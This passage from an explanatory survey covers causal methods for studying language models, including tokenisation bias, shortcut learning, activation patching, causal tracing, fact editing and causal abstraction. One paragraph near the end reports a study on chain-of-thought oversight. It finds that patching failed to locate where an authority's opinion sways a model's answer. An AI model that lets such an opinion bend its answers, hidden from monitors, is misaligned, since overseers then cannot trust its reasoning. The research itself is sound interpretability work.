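What a model learns from a text also depends on how a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens. The model reads "hello" as one token if the word is in the tokeniser's vocabulary, and otherwise as several, perhaps "he" and "llo". Words in the vocabulary are more common than words outside it, so comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of being in the vocabulary with the effect of being common.

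Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by adding one piece of text at a time until they reach a fixed size, such as 32,000. The piece ranked 31,999th gets its own token and the one ranked 32,001st doesn't, although they are about equally common. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, compared pieces on either side of this cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity:

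average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × included

Here f is a smooth function of rank (a straight line in the paper), "included" is 1 for pieces in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest, and ψ is the jump at the cut-off. The method assumes continuity, meaning the log-probability would change smoothly with rank if there were no cut-off.

In a model with 57 million weights, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cut-off and −10.60 just outside it. This jump of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string of characters 17 to 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million weights, the jump was about 1, which means that having its own token made a string about 2.7 times as probable. The estimate was unstable when the researchers used fewer than 500 pieces around the cut-off, but stable when they used at least 1,000 on each side.

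Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would have no tokenisation bias, since dividing a text into different tokens doesn't change its content. In the small model, however, the bias fell early in training and then grew, even as the model's predictions improved. They suggest that the bias could disadvantage languages whose words tokenisers split into more pieces, although they tested only English. The estimate strictly applies to tokens near the vocabulary cut-off, not to very common words. They had to train their own models because developers rarely publish which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next.

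### Shortcuts and stable relationships

These designs measure the effect of training data. How well a model generalises depends on which relationships it learned from that data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is trained to predict from referral letters whether patients are seriously ill. At the hospital that supplied the training data, staff usually put a red header on letters about serious cases. Predictions based on the header alone are right 90 per cent of the time, and those based on the symptoms alone are right 85 per cent of the time, so training for accuracy favours the header. At a second hospital, which uses red headers at random, a model that relies on the header is right only half the time. A model that relies on the symptoms is still right 85 per cent of the time if serious illness is as common there as at the first hospital.

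The header is a shortcut, a feature that predicts well until its link with the outcome changes. One hospital's habits created that link, whereas the illness itself causes the symptoms. Testing on more letters from the first hospital wouldn't reveal the problem and would even make the shortcut look like the better method. GPT-4's trouble with addition in base 9 is similar, in that a procedure worked well under the conditions common in training.

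Invariance methods are meant to prevent shortcuts by training a model on data from several sources and favouring relationships that hold in all of them. With letters from both hospitals, a model trained this way could learn to ignore the header. The method would not help if every hospital in the data used red headers in the same way. In practice the gains have been disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020, on seven image datasets, that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the methods designed to generalise better. That comparison doesn't cover today's language models, whose training text comes from a far wider range of sources.

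### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Even a stable causal relationship can lead to unstable predictions. The 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning* distinguishes causal tasks, in which a model predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal tasks, in which it predicts a cause from its effect. Predicting whether a customer was satisfied from their review is anticausal, because the opinion came before the text.

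Suppose 20 per cent of satisfied customers and 10 per cent of dissatisfied ones write that a product is "not bad". If half of all customers are satisfied, two thirds of those who use the phrase are satisfied. If only a fifth of all customers are satisfied, the share is one third. The best prediction for a customer who uses the phrase therefore changes from satisfied to dissatisfied, even though opinions affect wording in the same way in both cases.

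Jin's thesis bases two predictions on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that produces a cause and the process that turns it into an effect share no information, and either can change without the other. Unlabelled examples provide information only about a model's input. They should therefore help when the input is the effect (an anticausal task), because the effect carries information about how causes produce it, but not when the input is the cause (a causal task). Adapting a model to a new kind of text should work better in causal tasks, because the learned relationship between input and output stays the same.

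Jin first tested whether the principle applies to language, using translations whose original language was known. The original text causes the translation, so if the principle holds, describing the original first and then the translation should take less information than the reverse. It did in five of six datasets. For English texts translated into Spanish, describing the English first took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for describing the Spanish first.

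The next experiment used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and added random noise to whichever text counted as the effect. When English was the cause, extra unlabelled text raised the score for predicting the effect from 19.2 to 21.0, and the score for predicting the cause from 7.8 to 45.8. The noise may explain part of the difference between these gains, since extra text can't help a model predict random errors in the effect.

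A review of published results also agreed with the predictions:

| | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from unlabelled examples | 0.04 (55 results) | 1.70 (50 results) |
| Average gain from adaptation | 5.18 (22 results) | 1.26 (11 results) |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the tasks differ in more than causal direction. For example, summarising a text and classifying a review produce different outputs and are scored differently, so a one-point gain need not mean the same thing in both. The second row is also hard to interpret because it measures the improvement over a model that was not adapted. If the relationship stays the same, that model should already do well on the new text, so adaptation has less room to improve it. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), the paper behind this part of the thesis, recommends recording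 the causal direction whenever researchers collect language data, which would at least make such comparisons easier.

### A causal graph of abilities

Training that improves one ability may also improve others that depend on it. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jikai Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to infer such dependencies from a public leaderboard with six tests. Most models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned from a few base models, and the base model is a confounder. Suppose all models fine-tuned from one base model score about 60 in reasoning and 40 in maths, and all those from another score about 40 and 20. Reasoning scores then predict maths scores very well across the leaderboard, even if fine-tuning that improves reasoning has no effect on maths.

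They therefore analysed the versions of each base model separately. They assumed that a model's scores x are fixed mixtures of a few hidden abilities z, and that each ability depends on earlier ones and on an independent influence ε:

x = Gz

zᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + εᵢ

The mixture G must be the same for every base model, but the weights w can differ. For each base model, a standard algorithm finds combinations of scores that vary independently. Comparing these combinations across base models narrows down G and the order of the abilities.

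In the resulting graph of three abilities, general reasoning affects instruction-following, and both can affect advanced maths. The method doesn't fully determine the abilities, because each could also be a mixture of itself and earlier ones, so Jin and colleagues chose the versions that best matched a single test. They also settled on four base models after finding that the graph fitted less well with a fifth. According to a blog post of the same title (2025), when they added two smaller base models, the first ability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following. The link from instruction-following to maths was more robust.

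Controlling for the base model doesn't remove every confounder. Developers may include maths problems when they fine-tune a model on a broad mixture of instructions, which would improve both instruction-following and maths scores without either ability affecting the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats model size as a common cause of all abilities. Size could explain much of the correlation across the leaderboard, but not differences between versions of the same base model, which are normally the same size.

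### Changing the data directly

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch, so researchers can test the link from instruction-following to maths by experiment. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on about 500 examples from the instruction-following test itself. The table gives scores in per cent before and after:

| Base model | Instructions, before | Instructions, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
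|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 |

Maths scores improved in the two Qwen models but not in the other two, although the blog post also reports a gain for Llama-3-8B that the paper's figures don't show. The experiment partly supports the graph, which gives the link a larger weight in Qwen models than in Llama models and was not meant to cover Gemma. The researchers point out that the gain may come from putting answers in the required format rather than from better mathematics. The models' instruction scores may also overstate how much they learned, because they trained on the test's own examples.

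The experiment suggests that the leaderboard can overstate how much better instruction-following improves maths. On the leaderboard, the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B score on average 46 points higher than the base model on instruction-following and 26 points higher on maths, which is nearly 6 points in maths for every 10 in instruction-following. In the experiment, maths rose by less than 2 points for every 10. Much of this model's maths gain on the leaderboard therefore probably has another cause, such as maths problems in the tuning data. For Qwen2.5-7B the two figures are close, at about 4 points on the leaderboard and 3 in the experiment.

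The training experiments on models' explanations also show that learning can be narrow. Hase and Potts's training on cues in favour of an answer hardly helped with cues against one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used more varied training, which carried over to a new task. But the two projects differ in too many other ways to show that variety was the reason.

Training data also explains only part of what a model learns and how it generalises. In the experiments with hidden values in programs, models trained with reinforcement learning generalised better than models trained to imitate written solutions. This fits the difference that Elazar and colleagues found between BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the same text.

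The two kinds of evidence agree most closely on narrow learning. Older models often gave a familiar answer when the sentence required a different one, and newer models often fail to apply a trained skill when the form of the problem changes. The evidence agrees less on how one ability affects another, where the effect in the experiment depended on the base model. The estimates for memorisation and tokenisation still need a similar check. For memorisation, researchers could train several copies of a small model with a chosen set of texts and several without it, then compare the average difference between the two groups with the difference-in-differences estimate.

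## Which parts of a network carry a bias or a calculation?

To find which parts of a trained network produce a bias, researchers change its activations while it runs. Retraining the model on different data can only show where the bias came from. Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running list of numbers for the token. A neuron is a single number inside a layer.

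Activation patching is the main method for finding which parts of a network carry a bias or a calculation. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes.

### Gender in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between prompt and output. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word:

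y = P(he) / P(she)

In their example, "he" has a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so y is 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and y is 13.1. They express each effect as a proportional change:

Total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6

Direct effect = y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse) − 1

Indirect effect = y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse) − 1

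Here z is the activation of the component under study, and it replaces the risk note from the loan example. To measure the indirect effect, researchers run the prompt containing "nurse" but set the component's activation to its value from the "man" run. If doing this to one neuron raises y from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5.

Over 2,873 prompts about professions, the total effect averaged 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest, though it didn't rise steadily with model size. With random weights it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training, but not all of it is bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a y of 1 for "nurse" but could still have a y of 13.1 for "man", because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. This would give a total effect of 12.1. The components found with these prompts are therefore ones that handle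 gender, including those the model needs for correct grammar.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. The prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the possible continuations are "was caring" and "was screaming". Replacing "she" with "he" changes which person the pronoun stereotypically refers to, but both continuations remain equally grammatical. On this test the total effect rose from 0.12 in the smallest model to 1.05 in the largest, although the two models just below the largest scored about the same.

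Copying 10 of the small model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as copying all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. In one example, a head in layer 5 linked the pronoun to the person the stereotype suggests, and a head in layer 4 linked it to the other person. The figure of 10 makes the bias look more concentrated than it is, because when all 144 heads are copied, many of the remaining heads partly cancel out the effect of the others.

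Four per cent of the neurons were enough to match the full effect on the profession prompts. The neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0 in the small model, compared with 112.3 when all changed together. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but part of the gap arises because the effect is measured as a ratio. Two neurons that each multiply y by 10 have separate effects of 9 and a joint effect of 99, even if neither changes how the other works. The attention heads' separate effects, by contrast, added up to within 12 per cent of their joint effect.

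The method also works on models that process images. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies GLIP, an object detector that makes different mistakes in pictures of men and women. On one dataset, masking the people in the images reduced this bias by 32.6 per cent, while replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15.5 per cent. The text was only a list of object names, so it had less gender information to remove.

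### Arithmetic in GPT-J

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) looked for the parts of GPT-J that do arithmetic. They used pairs of questions that differ only in their numbers, with results r and r′, and copied one component's output from the run with result r into the run with result r′. They measured how far the probabilities moved towards r with the ratio measure from the word-problem experiments. It averages the rise in the probability of r, divided by its value before the copying, and the fall in the probability of r′, divided by its value afterwards.

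The effects were largest in the first MLP at the numbers, in attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and in the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. This suggested that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question, where the later MLPs compute the result.

To test this idea, they chose pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a component between these pairs should have no effect if it carries only the result, but should still have one if it carries the numbers. The MLPs in the second half of the network, at the last token, accounted for 40.2 per cent of the total MLP effect when the results differed and 4.4 per cent when they were the same. Three other models showed a similar drop.

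The measure may exaggerate the drop because its two terms have opposite signs when r and r′ are the same number. If the probability of that number rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the terms are 0.25 and −0.20, and the indirect effect, which is their average, is only 0.025. This cancellation shrinks moderate effects more than large ones, so it can also lower the later MLPs' share.

Comparisons with other tasks don't have this problem. The same MLPs accounted for 8.7 per cent of the effect when GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt, and 4.2 per cent when it answered factual questions. The researchers also ranked the 4,096 neurons in the output of one late MLP by importance. Half of the top 400 for sums in digits were also in the top 400 for sums in words. Only 22 to 23 per cent of the top neurons for arithmetic were also important for finding a number. For recalling facts, the overlap was 9 to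 10 per cent, which is what chance would produce.

### Facts in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a version of patching called causal tracing. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the restored run, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the clean run.

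Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90 to 1 per cent, and restoring one activation raises it to 31. The total effect is 89 percentage points, and that activation's indirect effect is 30.

Over 1,000 facts, the total effect in GPT-2 XL averaged 18.6 points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. They then built an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one of these MLPs to alter a fact, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000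 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

### Deletion, noise, patching and steering

Causal tracing damages the prompt with noise, whereas Vig and colleagues replaced it with another sensible prompt. This choice can change the results considerably. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the factual experiment but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with the replacement, where it hardly stood out.

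Zhang and Nanda also studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Adding noise and replacing words picked out different attention heads. With noise, one head appeared to make the model worse at this task, although earlier experiments had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise puts the network into states that never occur in ordinary use. They recommend replacing words, but don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, noise gave less concentrated effects than replacing words did.

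Researchers can also intervene without a corrupted prompt. They can delete a component's activation by setting it to zero, replace it with an average, or steer the model by pushing activations in a chosen direction with a chosen strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these interventions on one scale. Let a be a neuron's activation on a true statement and a′ its activation on a matching false one. Any new value can then be written as

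a(λ) = (a + a′) / 2 + λ × (a − a′) / 2

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, and at λ = −1 it gets the value from the false statement, as in activation patching. At λ = 0 it is halfway between these two values and no longer distinguishes true from false. Karvonen and Marks similarly moved activations to the midpoint between two groups to reduce bias in hiring. Values below −1 correspond to strong steering.

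Deleting a neuron by setting it to zero corresponds to a different λ depending on the neuron's activations. If the activations are 5 and 1, λ is −1.5, and if they are 9 and 5, λ is −3.5. Deleting the same neuron can therefore be a moderate intervention on one prompt and an extreme one on another, and in both of these cases it does more than remove the neuron's information.

The replacement prompt also determines which components the experiment can find. Changing "nurse" to "man" locates components that respond to gender in general. Changing "nurse" to "doctor" would focus on job stereotypes, but would also pick up every other difference between the two professions.

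The measure of the output matters too. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 1 per cent after corruption. A component that works against this answer can lower the probability by at most one point, so it will seem unimportant. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers before the model turns them into probabilities, because it has no such floor. They scale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

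recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after patching, the recovery is 2 / 8, or 0.25. The right measure is less obvious for other behaviours, such as anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) therefore checks that its measure tracks anchoring before using it to search the network.

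### Self-repair

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same with single attention heads on a wide range of text, although the compensation was incomplete and irregular. If a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and removing it leads other components to add 1.5 more, the score falls by only 0.5.

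Ahmad and colleagues argue that this compensation doesn't switch on when a component fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that strongly affected the verdict. Other components opposed these core neurons even in the intact model, in proportion to the strength of their signal. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which then looks like repair. For each of these components, the contribution to the correct verdict follows a straight line between λ = −1 and λ = 1:

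contribution = c + γλ

A negative γ marks a counterweight, a component that opposes the core neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, one such neuron lowered the score for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, but raised it by up to 3.9 as the researchers reversed the core signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at values in between fairly well, which is good evidence against a mechanism that turns on only after damage. But the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components.

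They also report that the core neurons carry 53 to 57 per cent of the effect of truth on the verdict. This figure counts the neurons' contribution twice, because it comes from giving them their "false" values on true statements and their "true" values on false ones. If the contributions simply add up, the indirect effect as Pearl defines it is about half as large, or roughly a quarter of the total effect.

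### The best place to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing results barely help predict whether an edit to GPT-J will succeed. ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing finds where facts are stored. If so, edits to a layer should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effects there. The paper tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

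These percentages overstate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, the researchers reached the same conclusion when they measured whether edits carried over to paraphrases and left similar facts unchanged. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

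Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. An edit to one layer can then override what other layers contribute, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the original fact. The tracing results can still be correct, because they concern where information passes through a network rather than where a change would be most effective. Neither experiment shows whether a located component is the only mechanism behind a behaviour.

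### How accurate are current methods?

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes too long in a large network. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output with respect to each activation:

estimated effect = slope × change in activation

If the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation and patching would change the activation by 4, the estimate is 2. The estimate is wrong if the slope changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond, and added a term for the change in slope. The table gives the average error for the five most important attention heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

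| Model and task | Attribution patching | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a sentence with the right name | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the first two tasks, but most of the error remains on factual recall. Such errors can hide important components. In GPT-2, the head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th by attribution patching and 12th after correction. *RelP* (2025) instead proposes replacing the slopes with coefficients from a different method of tracing a network's output back to its parts.

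Even exact effects of single components may not identify a group that works together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, therefore test whole circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them. They keep a proposed circuit intact, replace everything outside it with activations from another prompt, and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

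Each term is the difference in score between the two possible answers, and the empty circuit is the model with everything replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and averages the distance from 1, so a perfect method scores 0.

Lower scores are better, and random circuits score about 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, a refined form of attribution patching that averages slopes over several steps scored 0.01 on completing sentences with names, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.14 on simple multiple-choice questions and 0.22 on harder science questions. With a score of 0.01, the method could fail completely only for circuits with up to about 1 per cent of the connections, although that is still thousands of connections in a model of this size. Exact patching of single connections scored 0.02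 on the name task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in a small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, or that the effects of patching connections separately don't predict the effect of patching them together.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a competition on the same benchmark. Results improved when entrants combined several methods, and when they discarded connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. But the entry that discarded these unstable connections did far worse than ordinary attribution patching with Llama on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.45 against 0.09, where lower is better.

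The benchmark also tests whether researchers can locate one step of a calculation. In 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so a 1 carries to the tens. If the experimenter copies in the "no carry" state from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best method produced the predicted answer in 65 per cent of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and 44 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. For the final answer to easy science questions, the best methods reached 99 to 100 per cent. The lower figures for the carry may mean that the methods missed it, or that the models don't add the way people learn to at school.

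Evidence on larger models is scarce. The largest model in these comparisons has 9 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as the chatbot whose reasoning Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023. Some behaviours may not be confined to a small part of the network. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports seven patching tests to locate the influence of an authority's opinion on a model's answer. An initial scan suggested some locations, but patching them didn't have the expected effect, and the result did not hold on new data. The influence may be spread across the network, or these methods may be unable to find it.

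## When does an experiment inside a network identify how it works?

Activation patching suggested that the later MLPs in GPT-J compute the result of a sum, but it didn't show how. To test whether the network uses a proposed algorithm, a researcher has to work out how the network should behave after an internal intervention if it does, then check whether it behaves that way. Researchers call this approach causal abstraction, because it treats a short algorithm as a simplified description of a much larger causal system.

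### Matching an algorithm to activations

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the approach with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then the third. In the causal graph of this algorithm, arrows run from x and y to an intermediate total S, and from S and z to the answer:

S = x + y

answer = S + z

The researcher then picks a location L in the network that might hold S. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, for which the answer is normally 6, but replaces the activations at L with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6, for which S is 9. If L holds S, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If L holds only x, it should answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L holds all three numbers, it should answer 4 + 5 + 6 = 15.

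This swap, called an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact output. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches that prediction. The test is stricter than training a classifier to read S from the activations, because a classifier can also find information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering in the same terms.

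Even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't show that L holds the total of x and y. Copying L also gives 12 if L holds the two numbers separately and the network adds them later. The researcher can tell these cases apart by looking for a part of L that carries x alone. If copying that part changes the answer from 6 to 9, the network hasn't yet replaced the two numbers with their total.

### Learning the match

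Trying every set of neurons as a possible L takes too long in a large network. It can also fail, because a network may spread one variable over several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a small network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two neurons are

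h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. When only q is true, the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false". Changing p to true should change the answer. But copying h₁ from a run in which both are true gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays the same. Neither neuron holds p by itself.

The direction d = (0.94, 0.34) does hold p. Instead of copying a neuron, the researcher copies the position along d:

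h′ = h + ⟨h_source − h, d⟩ d

This changes the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by keeping the network's weights fixed and training the directions until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues used it to reach 100 per cent interchange accuracy on two tasks. In one, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects shared the same relation (equal or unequal). In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". In the language model, what looked like a representation of the relation between the two words turned out to be the two words stored together, the ambiguity described above. In the equality network, they could not split the representation of the relations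 into representations of the separate objects.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then searched each of its 12 layers for the numbers and their sums. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the final total. In between, x + y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But no partial sum fitted all inputs. The model seems to represent different quantities for different inputs, so the researchers propose combining several algorithms and choosing among them by input.

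The hypothesis that a layer already holds the final total scored 100 per cent at every layer, even those where the numbers were still separate. This hypothesis will always pass the test if the experiment copies everything that affects the answer. A high score is therefore informative only if the proposed algorithm makes predictions that a cruder explanation would get wrong.

### When the map does the calculation

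DAS looks for straight directions, so it maps activations to variables linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, arbitrarily flexible maps can match any algorithm perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main two conditions are that each layer's activations still determine the input exactly, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

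The sum example shows roughly why. A flexible map could take 1, 2 and 3 from one run and 4, 5 and 6 from the other, compute the algorithm's prediction of 12, and output activations that make the network answer 12. The swap would succeed, but the map rather than the network would have done the addition.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for Pythia language models, using sentences like the one about John and Mary, which the model has to complete with the right name. Flexible maps reached almost perfect interchange accuracy even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

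The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, so the map had probably learned the particular names. Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy that rose as the model learned the task. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task.

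*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers have yet to find a causal variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly. This is modest evidence for linear maps, since most searches cover only variables stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Running the same search on a network with random weights, and testing the result on new kinds of input, would catch the failures they found.

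### Several explanations that all fit

Limiting the maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions so that they could check a very large number of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates. They also took two algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms matched the network with 100 per cent interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways.

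When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can hold the same value in both places. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, although the number levelled off after four functions.

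Two different algorithms fit one network perfectly, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that this problem might disappear in large language models, but they ask anyone who believes so to show why.

### Dormant pathways

A swap can also succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

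(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected, so it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero. The third carries the input to the output. If we take the direction halfway between the first two neurons and copy the position along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run, even though the swap did not change the third neuron.

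They then looked for this effect in GPT-2, using sentences that end in one of two names. They copied activations between sentences that mention the names in opposite orders, and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100 per cent means the average gap is zero, and a larger reduction means the wrong name scores higher on average.

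| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole running list of numbers at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in that list | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference, but copying a single direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction activates a dormant pathway. They accept the direction in the running list as real because further experiments and earlier work on this task support it. They also suggest that dormant pathways explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little effect.

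In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these are ordinary facts about how networks spread information over neurons. They apply the check from the table, removing the disconnected part, to the third neuron in the small network. This leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the one neuron that determines the output.

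This calculation leaves the vector shorter than the formula for the swap requires. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way as this one. The small network therefore can't be used to test whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the three neurons exchanges their roles.

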